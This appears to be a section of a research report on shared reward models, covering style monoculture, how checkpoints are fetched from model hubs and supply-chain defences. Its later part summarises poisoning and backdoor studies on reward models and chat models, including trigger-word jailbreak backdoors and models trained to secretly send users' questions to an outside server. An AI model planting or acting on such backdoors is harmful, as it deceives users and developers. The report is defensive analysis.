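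A reward model also favours some policies over others. Malik and colleagues had reward models score eight chat models' answers to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favoured answers from their own base model's family. This bias remained among reward models trained on the same data. It matters most when a developer mixes answers from several models, as Apertus did with Llama and Qwen answers and a Llama-based Skywork reward model. Developers who do this with the same reward model could all move their policies towards Llama's style. The effect is probably modest. *One Bias After Another* estimates that sensitivity to a particular model's style accounts, on average, for about 1% of the variation in how reward models rank answers, and for 4% to 16% for some models.

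### The closest experiments

Razin and colleagues ran the closest experiment to one that would answer this question. They trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against each of four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the ground-truth score most varied from policy to policy. The lowest-ranked one, RM-Gemma-2B, gave every policy's answers the most widely spread scores, and training against it increased its own score the most, but this didn't lead to a higher ground-truth score.

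Policies that share a reward model may therefore pick up its faults at different speeds. Razin and colleagues measured average scores and didn't check whether the policies failed on the same prompts. Their design would allow that check, because it includes pairs of policies that share a reward model and pairs that don't. A researcher could rerun their published code, have an outside judge mark the failures, and compare the ratio for the two kinds of pair.

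The Princeton team's SimPO checkpoints allow a test that needs no new training. They include a Llama model trained on PairRM's labels, another trained on ArmoRM's, and a Gemma model trained on ArmoRM's. If sharing a reward model makes models fail on the same inputs, the Gemma model should have a higher ratio with the ArmoRM version of Llama than with the PairRM version. The two Llama versions also differ in their SimPO settings, so the result would need to be checked on the checkpoints trained with other losses.

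### Chat models already give similar answers

Chat models give similar answers even when they are not known to share a reward model. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

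Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but mentioned shared data and training on other models' output as possibilities. Their findings suggest that reward models could also contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six top-ranked reward models. The scores tracked human ratings less well among answers that people liked about equally, and the reward models often scored such answers differently. Developers who train with the same reward model could therefore teach their chat models the same arbitrary preference.

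The similarity figures look less striking against a stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline, and such answers have little in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs from the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. It is hard to say how much of it is unusual without human answers to the same prompts.

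#### Before or after the reward model?

If the similarity comes from pretraining, replacing the reward model won't remove it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) sampled answers from four Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, for most prompts a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 on this scale, so a modest rise above that level could still matter.

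Fortier and colleagues' experiment with metaphors is more convincing because it counts ideas directly. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors but none about the topics they planned to test. The model still had clear favourites, such as comparing time to a river. One added example comparing time to a sandwich didn't change this, and the model needed five to seven copies to learn the new comparison. The favourites therefore probably came from pretraining, although a reward model had a small part in the experiment, since the team used Tülu 3's to choose which checkpoint to keep.

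Preference training can still make a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares three stages of Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, using ten answers to each of 200 questions. When grouped by shared words, the base model's ten answers formed 9.3 groups on average, compared with 8.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 8.0 after DPO. The paper calls DPO the main cause because the share of questions with only one group rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage, but supervised fine-tuning and DPO reduced the average number of groups about equally. This study and the one by Fortier and colleagues both compare answers from the same model, so they don't show whether preference training makes different models more alike.

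#### Similar wording and similar failures

A reward model that favours bullet points could make several chat models' answers look alike without making the models wrong about the same things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The code had become more alike in wording since ChatGPT's release, and by May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a random seed used the number 42. Burtch found no such change in the approaches people took.

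### The answer depends on the baseline

Models can also fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose three systems share no component, and each fails on 42% of the hardest fifth of prompts and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. If their failures are independent at each level of difficulty, all three fail on about 1.5% of prompts, which is 15 times the 0.1% expected if every prompt were equally hard. The 4% in the earlier example is only 2.7 times this 1.5% baseline.

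In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two collections of multiple-choice results, one with 72 language models and one with 451. Earlier methods, which accounted for the models' accuracy but not question difficulty, had found strong correlations between models. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative.

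This correction can also hide real monoculture. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a question that every model got wrong because of a shared flaw looked like a hard question. They found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added other developers' models. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

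The comparison must therefore include chat models trained without the shared reward model under study. If every chat model in the sample had learned from Skywork's scores, failures caused by Skywork's faults would look like failures caused by hard prompts. The test with Princeton's checkpoints largely avoids this problem because it changes Llama's reward model and keeps the prompts and the Gemma model the same.

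### Training models that fail separately

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) asked in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether a developer with a single dataset can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same input. One way is to train each model on a separate part of the data. If each model has a 10% chance of failing on a particular input, there is a 0.1% chance that three models all fail on it. But each part has to be large enough to train an accurate model, so three models need three times as much data as one.

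Retraining on the same data with different random seeds is cheaper, but it helps only with errors that depend on the seed. Cohen and colleagues proved that it works for replicable learning methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples of data when the seed is fixed. The sample therefore has little effect on which errors occur, so new seeds give nearly independent chances of avoiding them, and the probability that every model fails shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

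Training with new seeds doesn't add information that the data lacks. If a training set happens to contain no examples from a small group of qualified applicants, every model trained on it may reject them. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed to reduce the probability of a joint failure to $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\log(1/\gamma)$.

A reward-model developer could apply the idea by releasing several checkpoints trained with different seeds, so that downstream teams don't all use the same one. This would add some variety, since Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models often disagreed about the best answer even when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. It might help with faults that vary between training runs, as the preference for male or female pronouns seems to. A fault in the preference labels would still affect every checkpoint. The proofs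 cover only yes-or-no classification with known correct answers, so they don't guarantee the method would work for reward models.

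## How does a checkpoint get from a model hub into a training run, and where can it be replaced?

A training script usually identifies its reward model by an account name and a model name, such as `Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2`. This name refers to whatever files the hub holds under it when the script runs. Two teams that use the same name will normally get the same reward model, but anyone who can change those files can replace the model for both teams.

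### Which reward models do training frameworks name?

Many teams use an open framework, a software package that runs the training once the user fills in its settings. If a popular framework set a public reward model as the default, many projects could end up using that model without anyone choosing it. A model named in a tutorial has less influence because users have to copy the name themselves.

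The framework verl has a preset path for the reward model, but not a working default. The settings in verl's *Config Explanation* give the path as `~/models/Anomy-RM-v0.1`, a folder on the user's own machine, and leave the reward model off. Until the user turns it on, verl ignores the path and calculates rewards with ordinary functions, such as one that checks a mathematics answer. FsfairX does not appear in these documented settings or in the documentation for version 0.4.1, which gives the same path.

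Ding's *Reward Loop* (2026), verl's guide to its current scoring system, gives the public model `Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2` as an example of a scalar reward model, but users must still enter a path themselves. SGLang's *Reward Models*, a page about running reward models on a server, uses the same checkpoint as an example.

CAMEL, a framework for building AI agents, includes a component written for Skywork's reward models. According to CAMEL-AI's *SkyworkRewardModel*, the component downloads the model from Hugging Face. The user chooses the checkpoint, but none of the documented parameters fixes its version.

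The quick-start command in *PPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's guide to its TRL library, uses a "dummy reward model" from the research group EleutherAI only to test that the software runs.

| Software | Reward model named | Status |
|---|---|---|
| verl, PPO settings | `~/models/Anomy-RM-v0.1` | Preset local path, with the reward model off |
| verl, scoring guide | `Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2` | Example of a scalar reward model |
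| verl, scoring guide | `dyyyyyyyy/FAPO-GenRM-4B` | Example of a generative reward model |
| SGLang | `Skywork/Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2` | Example of a supported model |
| SGLang | `Qwen/Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B` | Example in a launch command |
| CAMEL | Skywork reward models | Dedicated component; the user chooses the checkpoint |
| TRL | A model from EleutherAI | Placeholder in a test command |

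None of these documents sets a default public reward model for real training, but verl and SGLang both use the same 2024 Skywork checkpoint as their example. Users' copying of such examples may be one reason the checkpoint stayed popular after Skywork released a better successor.

### From a name to a score

When a script loads a reward model from Hugging Face, the process is roughly as follows:

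1. The script passes the model's name to a loading function.
2. The function looks up the repository, the folder of files that belongs to that name. Unless the script asks for a particular revision, it gets the latest version on the main branch.
3. The function downloads the files and keeps a copy on the local machine. Later runs reuse this copy if the hub's version has not changed.
4. The loading code reads a configuration file to find out what kind of network to build, then fills the network with the downloaded weights.
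5. The framework converts each prompt and answer into the reward model's conversation format, splits the text into tokens and runs the network to get a score.

The second step makes the result depend on when the code runs. sfairXC's sample code for FsfairX loads both the model and its tokenizer by name, without specifying a revision. A file listing from June 2024 shows that sfairXC had made 14 commits, or saved changes, the latest of which was `d3a830f`. The account's overview page says the model was last updated on October 14, 2024. The same sample code would therefore have fetched one version of the repository in June and another after the October update. That update could have changed only the description page, as `d3a830f` did, but the code would have loaded new weights in the same way.

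Altering the files that define a reward model's tokenizer or conversation template can also change its scores, even if the weights stay the same. The tokenizer determines how the text is split, and the template marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. When the policy and the reward model use different templates, verl can turn the policy's tokens back into plain text and apply the reward model's template before scoring. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists both tokenizer manipulation and tampered weights among the risks of distributing models.

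A repository name is also unique only within one hub. According to verl's *GSM8K Example*, users can enter a Hugging Face name as the path to the policy, and one environment setting makes verl download from ModelScope, another hub, instead. The same account name can belong to different owners on the two hubs, so a record of a training run needs to include the hub.

In some runs, the training code never handles the reward model's files. In the system Ding describes, each reward model runs on its own server, and a router at a single address passes requests to the servers. The training code sends text to that address and gets back a number that doesn't identify the weights that produced it. A team that wants to check the files has to do so on the servers that load them.

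### Where could another checkpoint take its place?

Researchers have paid much less attention to hubs than to the models on them. *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected 238 papers and 31 online reports about risks in the supply chain of large language models. It counted 218 works on artifacts such as models, data and code, but only 11 on platforms, a category that includes hubs, hardware and cloud services.

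#### Control of the name

Someone who takes over a developer's account can upload different files under a name that other teams already trust. Those teams therefore depend on the publisher's account security, and the publisher may be a very small group. The account that published FsfairX listed three members in 2026.

A deleted or renamed account creates a similar risk. If the hub lets somebody else register the old name, scripts that still use it could download the new owner's files. A hub can prevent this by permanently reserving old names. This matters for reward models because people keep using old ones, such as ArmoRM, for years.

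An attacker can upload a model under a look-alike name without access to the original account. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites a 2025 study of malicious Hugging Face repositories that pose as popular models. Genuine reward models are also easy to confuse. `Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2` is the second version of Skywork's first-generation model, while `Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B` belongs to the second generation. A team that picked the older one by mistake would get a much weaker model.

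Copies under other accounts also make it harder to tell which checkpoint a user has loaded. The sample code on the page for *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM clone* loads sfairXC's original rather than the files uploaded by the clone's owner, which may differ.

The rightful owner can also change the files on the main branch, perhaps to fix a bug. A team that labels half of its data before the change and half after it would then have used two reward models without knowing it, and the two models' scores may not be on the same scale.

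#### Code that runs during loading

Older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The newer safetensors format stores the weights as plain data and cannot carry such code. FsfairX's weights are in safetensors files.

Hubs scan for dangerous pickle files, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that carefully hidden code can get past current scanners. They also cite a 2025 study in which a malicious configuration file caused code to run during loading with the weights unchanged, which a safe weight format does not prevent.

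Other repositories openly include Python code that the user must allow to run. Reward models with unusual outputs are particularly likely to need such code, because the standard loading code expects an ordinary network with a single-score head. According to SGLang, some reward models may require the setting that permits it. In verl's documented settings, this permission is off for the policy and the reward model but on for the tokenizer that prepares the training data.

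Malicious code has the same access as the training job, so it could copy private data or tamper with the policy's weights directly. An attacker who can run code therefore does not need to alter the reward model's scores.

#### The loading software

An attacker can target the software that loads a checkpoint instead of the checkpoint. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on the library behind YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images. The attackers changed the parts of the library that download and load models so that they ran cryptocurrency-mining malware before the model loaded. Checking the YOLO weights would not have revealed the problem, because the attackers had not changed them.

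That attack did not involve a reward model, and none of the flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues name is a reward model. Their examples include an image-generation pipeline for software tests, a sentiment classifier and a medical language model. This is weak evidence that reward models are safe, because a reward model with altered scores would be hard to recognize and the scanners used in their study do not check for one.

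### What happened to 16,977 flagged models

Nguyen and colleagues examined what developers do with Hugging Face models after a security scanner has flagged them. They started with the 16,977 models listed in January 2026 in a database run by the security company Protect AI, whose scanner Hugging Face has built into its site. They searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find derivatives and hosted applications.

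| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A mention does not always mean that anyone runs the model. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software tests. The most mentioned model outside testing was the sentiment classifier, with 594 mentions in 449 repositories. Only four of its 24 derivatives had switched to safetensors.

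Four models accounted for about half of the 419 derivatives, with 100, 50, 32 and 24.

Nguyen and colleagues' method would miss most of a reward model's influence. They found derivatives through the field that records a model's base checkpoint, which would not identify chat models trained against a flagged reward model or datasets that the reward model had labelled.

#### Did anyone check the files?

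Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories to find out how developers load these models. They converted each file into a graph that traces the model's name through the program, then used an algorithm to extract the most common structures, which fell into four groups. Some programs passed the name directly to a loading function, some stored it in a variable first, some sent it through a function of their own, and some loaded the model only if a certain condition was met.

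No pattern in any group included a check of the file's hash or the model's origin. The conditions were practical, such as whether the program already had a saved copy.

The result is strong evidence that checks are rare among projects that use flagged models, but it doesn't establish that no project checks its models. The algorithm kept only frequent patterns, so it could have missed a check that only a handful of developers wrote. A team might also verify files in a separate deployment script. And every project in the sample used a flagged model, so the most careful developers may be missing from it.

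Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether programs loaded models in ways that exposed them to each model's particular weakness. In 553 of 554 relevant cases, they did. In 272 of these, the developers used a loading function that lacked the relevant safeguard. In another 261, they omitted an available safeguard or turned it off. Separately, 48 cases explicitly allowed code from the model's repository to run. The researchers read the programs without running them, so they found exposure, not confirmed attacks.

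The study is mostly about unsafe files. The database has a category for hidden backdoors in a network's design, but no model in the loading analysis was flagged for one. The scanner did not check for poisoned training data. A reward model that scored certain answers too highly could therefore be stored in a safe format, run no code and trigger no warning.

### What each defence covers

#### Fixed revisions

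A script can specify a commit instead of loading the latest version. Each commit has an identifier calculated from its contents and history, so the developer can't change the files without changing the full identifier. A version tag offers less protection because the repository's owner can move it to another commit. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face recommends pinning the revision but does not require it.

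A fixed revision also protects against most problems with account names. If a new owner takes over a deleted name, the old commit will not exist in the new repository, so the download will fail instead of fetching different files without warning. But a fixed revision doesn't help if the files were already bad when the team chose it. The team will keep getting those files, even after a correction is published, until it changes the setting. The custom code that some models need can also come from another repository, which needs its own fixed revision.

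#### File hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With the common SHA-256 method, changing one weight out of eight billion produces a completely different fingerprint, and the chance that two different files match by accident is about $2^{-256}$. A team can record the hashes when it first tests a reward model and compare them before every run. This works wherever the file came from, whether a shared disk, another hub or a copy like the FsfairX clone. The team has to hash the configuration, tokenizer, template and any custom code as well as the weights, because these also affect the score.

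If the team takes the expected hash from the model's own page, someone who controls the account can replace both the file and the hash, and the two will still match. It is safer to take the hash from a second source, such as a published paper.

Hashes can also reveal changes to labelled data. Nguyen and colleagues report that Hugging Face's Datasets library can verify the checksums of downloaded files but skips this step by default to save time. A team that loads preference pairs with the default setting could train on altered labels without noticing.

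#### Safe formats and restricted loading

Safetensors removes the danger of code hidden in a weight file. Disabling custom code closes off another way to run malicious code, but some reward models then no longer load. Natanzi and Tang also recommend sandboxed loaders, which open the model in an isolated environment to limit the damage malicious code can do. These measures protect the computer but don't stop someone from tampering with the model's scores, because altered weights are still valid numbers.

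#### Signatures

The developer can also sign the files' hashes with a private key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal to apply this to machine-learning models. If the developer keeps the key separate from the hub account, someone who takes over the account can upload new files but cannot sign them. Unlike a fixed hash, signatures also let a developer release an update that users can trust.

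An attacker who steals a developer's signing key can sign anything, and users need a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which developer. A signature identifies the signer but is not evidence that the model is good.

#### Mirrored copies

A team can keep its own copy of the reward model and load only that. The copy remains available if the developer deletes the original, and later changes on the hub can't affect it. This is also the simplest way to keep an old experiment reproducible. But the copy preserves any fault in the version the team downloaded. Anyone who can write to the team's storage can also replace the files, so the team needs to check their hashes as well.

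| Defence | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed revision | Later changes under the same name | Faults already in that revision |
| File hashes | Any difference from a known copy | Faults in the known copy |
| Safe format | Code hidden in the weight file | Altered weights; code in other files |
| Signature | Files from anyone without the developer's key | Stolen keys; faults the developer signed |
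| Mirrored copy | Deletion or replacement on the hub | Faults in the copied version; changes to the mirror |

#### Making the checks routine

Ordinary software has better support for these measures. Package managers for JavaScript and Python can record every dependency's hash in a file, and audit tools warn developers when a dependency has a known weakness. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. Scanner warnings appear on the hub's page, which developers may never see if they load a model by name in a script.

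The problem may be easier to fix than one would expect from the number of frameworks, because several in the study, including Keras, TensorFlow and Ultralytics, ultimately relied on the same few Hugging Face functions to fetch models. If those functions warned users about flagged models, many projects would get the warning without changing their code. The functions could also require a fixed revision by default, though that would inconvenience the many users who want the latest version.

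### Faults from before publication

None of these defences detects a reward model that was corrupted before its developer published it, because the files would still match their hashes, the revision would be correct, and the signature would be genuine.

The RewardBench contamination in Skywork's first release was unintentional and occurred before publication. The files were exactly what Skywork intended to release, so checking their authenticity could not have revealed the overlap. Lambert could find it only because Skywork had published the training data.

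Natanzi and Tang list signed files, sandboxing and reproducible builds as defences against tampering with a finished model. They address corrupted preference data separately, with records of where the data came from, signed datasets, scans for poisoned examples and private evaluations. A signed record of the training process could connect the two problems. If it showed, for instance, that ArmoRM had labelled most of a reward model's preference pairs, users could find every later model that depended on those labels. The record would not show whether the labels were poisoned, so someone would still have to examine the data or test how the reward model scores answers.

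## How far would one corrupted reward model reach?

A corrupted checkpoint is a reward model whose scores somebody has deliberately altered, by poisoning its training data or replacing its files. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warned that one compromised model could spread backdoors to the many models built from it. But a reward model's weights never enter the chat model, so its corruption spreads only if the altered scores change what the chat model learns to write.

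### Fooling the reward model is easier than changing the policy

In most experiments, researchers plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally.

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the case of a corrupted download, because its attacker supplies the finished reward model. The researchers poisoned 10% of the data for a small reward model that judged film reviews, then used it to train GPT-2. When the trigger was present, the attack worked on the reward model 97% of the time and on the trained policy 98% of the time. But the policy only had to label reviews as positive or negative, and they had put the trigger in its training prompts.

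Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a harder attack, in which a dishonest annotator wants a secret word to switch off a chat model's safety training on any topic. They poisoned part of a set of about 42,500 preference pairs, trained Llama 2 reward models on it, and used the 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B policies with PPO. The table gives the 7B reward model's accuracy at preferring the safer answer.

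| Share of pairs poisoned | Accuracy on ordinary prompts | Accuracy when the secret word is present | Policy's answers when the secret word is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | Safe |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | Safe |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Safe after one pass of PPO, harmful after two |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | Safe |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Often harmful |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | More harmful |

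Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, about 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger word was present. At 4%, the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in about 70% of pairs with the trigger word, but the policy still answered safely. Larger policies were no more resistant than smaller ones.

The mathematics of the two stages helps explain the gap. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the scores of the better and the worse answer. With a correct label, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\nabla\Delta$. With a flipped label it is $\sigma(\Delta)\nabla\Delta$. The difference between them is

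$$\sigma(\Delta)\nabla\Delta + (1-\sigma(\Delta))\nabla\Delta = \nabla\Delta$$

The $\sigma$ terms cancel, so a flipped label shifts the reward model's update by the same amount regardless of the model's confidence. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves this kind of result for reward models but not for the policy, where the effect also depends on the training algorithm and the penalty for drifting. The reward model also can't reward a harmful answer to a prompt containing the trigger until the policy generates one.

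#### Corruption that needs no trigger

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used an attack called RankPoison to make a chat model wordier. The attack flipped 5% of the labels used to train a LLaMA 7B reward model and left the policy's fine-tuning data clean, so any change had to come through the reward model. The reward model scored the longer of two answers higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up only from 41.5%. But the policy trained with it gave longer answers than a cleanly trained one on 73% of prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. In another test, the share of answers with exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

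Here a modest change in the reward model had a large effect on the policy, the reverse of what happened with the secret word. The policy can write a longer answer to any prompt, and a longer answer can still be safe, so the new preference didn't conflict with the rest of the training.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to make a chat model praise or criticize a named target, such as Coca Cola or refugees. They added poisoned pairs amounting to 1% of one preference dataset and 4.6% of another. A 3-billion-parameter reward model then picked the best of 32 answers per prompt, and an 11-billion-parameter policy trained on its choices for three rounds. The attack worked in 18 of 24 cases, and criticism was harder to plant than praise. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, the policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers, even when the prompt was unrelated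 to the target.

In these experiments, the attacker also poisoned the policy's fine-tuning data, which made the policy more likely to produce the wanted mention before the reward model was used to train it. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned policy already produced the mention in more than 5.3% of its answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could corrupt only the reward model would probably need a policy that reached that rate without poisoned data. At that rate, about 82% of prompts would have at least one answer with the mention among 32 samples, compared with 3% of prompts at a rate of 0.1%.

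#### Poisoning preference data directly

An attacker who poisons the preference pairs has one less stage to get through with DPO. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, compared with at least 4% for PPO. Most of that difference comes from how they chose the pairs. A Llama 2 model scored 3.42 on GPT-4's five-point harmfulness scale after they poisoned the most influential 0.5% of pairs, 3.43 after a random 4%, and 2.26 after a random 0.5%.

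Finding the influential pairs required a copy of the policy trained on clean data. Llama 2's influential pairs had almost no overlap with those of the other two models tested. Someone who publishes a corrupted reward model for unknown users couldn't tailor it to their policies in this way.

In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the secret word with a natural trigger, anger in a violent request. With 1% of the data poisoned, Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 72% of violent requests with angry wording it hadn't seen in training. The attack was slightly weaker with PPO. At the same poisoning rate, Gemma 2B gave harmful answers to 57% of such requests when trained with PPO, compared with 62% with DPO.

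This is a much stronger result for PPO than the 5% threshold suggests, but the two studies are hard to compare. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had found that a backdoor limited to one topic needed less poison. The Gemma model also gave harmful answers to 22% of ordinary prompts, so the backdoor can't account for all of the 57%.

| Study | What the researchers corrupted | Chat models | Poisoned share | Effect on the chat model |
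|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model | GPT-2 | 10% | Wrong review labels after the trigger, 98% success |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and fine-tuning data | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Wang and colleagues (RankPoison) | Reward model | LLaMA 7B | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Reward model and fine-tuning data | FLAN-T5, 11B | 1% and 4.6% | 18 of 24 attacks worked |
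| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Preference data used directly | Three 7B models | 0.5% chosen, or 4% to 5% random | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Dutta and colleagues | Preference data, mostly used directly | Six models, 1B to 8B | 1% and 10% | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests |

Corruption can also enter training at other points. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes training software that secretly alters the user's preference data on chosen topics. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when automatic checks supply the reward.

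### How a public checkpoint differs from the experiments

The poisoning thresholds apply to an attacker who controls a few labels. Someone who publishes a reward model controls all of its training, so they can poison as much of the data as they like, as long as the model still does well on ordinary prompts. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, it did so even with 10% of the data poisoned.

But the publisher doesn't choose the prompts that other teams train on. Rando and Tramèr reused the reward model's prompts for PPO, so poisoning 5% of the pairs also put the secret word in 5% of the policy's prompts. In Rufus-Air's set of 75,815 prompts, 5% would be about 3,800. If the word naturally occurs once in a million prompts, there is a 7% chance that it appears anywhere in that set. If it doesn't appear, the policy gets no training signal about the trigger.

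A public reward model is therefore a poor way to spread a secret-word backdoor through training, but a better way to spread a constant preference, such as praise for a brand, or a preference tied to a common cue. When RankPoison targeted questions beginning with "How", the policy gave longer answers than the clean model to 70% of those questions and 54% of the others.

Best-of-n reranking is an exception because the reward model is still in use when people type their prompts. If the corruption works as intended, a user who knows the secret word can make the reward model pick the worst of the n answers by including the word in a prompt. Removing the reward model ends the problem.

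#### Drift penalties and mixed rewards

The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make a large difference. Suppose that a policy shows some behaviour in a fraction $p$ of its answers, and that the corrupted reward model adds a bonus $b$ to the score of those answers but otherwise scores all answers equally. At the optimum of the standard reinforcement learning objective, the new fraction is

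$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{b/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{b/\beta}}$$

If $p$ is 0.1% and $b$ is one point, the behaviour would rise to 96% of answers under a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, it would reach only 0.7%. Real training stops short of the optimum, but Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$ made poisoning more effective in DPO.

Mixing rewards helps in the same way. If the corrupted score makes up a quarter of the total reward and the other rewards don't depend on the behaviour, the bonus shrinks to a quarter of a point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the behaviour would then reach 1.2% instead of 96%. QRPO, the method behind Apertus, limits the effect because it uses ranks. Even for the top-ranked answer, its target probability was about 33 times the original, so a behaviour at 0.1% would have a target of about 3%, however large the bonus.

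### Later training can weaken the change or strengthen it

A planted behaviour can grow as a developer keeps training a model, as Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would occasionally send the user's question to an outside server, which returned good answers. After this fine-tuning, the models did so at most 0.2% of the time.

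The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with clean data and an untampered reward. The rate of the behaviour rose to 40–98% on training prompts and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones. For Qwen, the rate on training prompts stayed at zero for 144 steps and approached 100% by step 300. The server's answers were better than the model's own, so using the server earned more reward and training reinforced it.

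The growth depended on the model already showing some of the behaviour. A Qwen model with less poison in its fine-tuning data went through the same 600 steps without developing it. Lai and colleagues also expect reinforcement learning to suppress behaviours that lower the reward and not to amplify those unrelated to it. If so, a later stage that rewards only correct mathematics would not strengthen a brand preference learned from a corrupted reward model, though it could strengthen a habit that happened to raise test scores.

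Backdoors can also survive training meant to remove them. Lai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which they lasted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training. Apertus and Rufus-Air both used their reward models in the last stage of training, which left little later training that could remove any backdoor.

### An estimate of the reach

The expected number of affected chat models is a sum over the $N$ projects that use the checkpoint:

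$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \, c_i \, s_i \, u_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the chance that project $i$ took the corrupted version, $c_i$ the chance that that version changed the policy, $s_i$ the chance that the change survived later training, and $u_i$ the chance that nobody noticed. Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

The table shows two cases of a constant preference, such as favouring a brand. All the inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a public reward model.

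| | Corrupted before release | File replaced for two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Projects using the checkpoint over two years | 100 | 100 |
| Took the corrupted version | 100% | 4% |
| It changed the policy | 30% | 30% |
| The change survived later training | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody noticed | 90% | 50% |
| Expected number of affected chat models | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The 4% comes from assumptions about how teams download files. Suppose that half of the projects download the model once, at a random time in the 104 weeks, and keep their copy. Each has a 2/104 chance, or about 2%, of downloading it during the two bad weeks. Another 30% load the latest version throughout an eight-week project, so their chance of getting the bad file is about 10/104, or 10%. The remaining 20% specified an earlier revision and are safe. The average across all projects is 3.8%. The corruption is more likely to be noticed in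 this case, because whoever restored the file presumably had a reason and may have warned its users. Even so, a team that saved the file during those two weeks may keep using it long after the hub has the right one.

The type of corruption matters as much as the timing. If the corruption depends on a secret word that downstream prompts almost never contain, a 1% chance of changing the policy may be more realistic than 30%. The expected number in the first case would then fall from 13.5 to 0.45.

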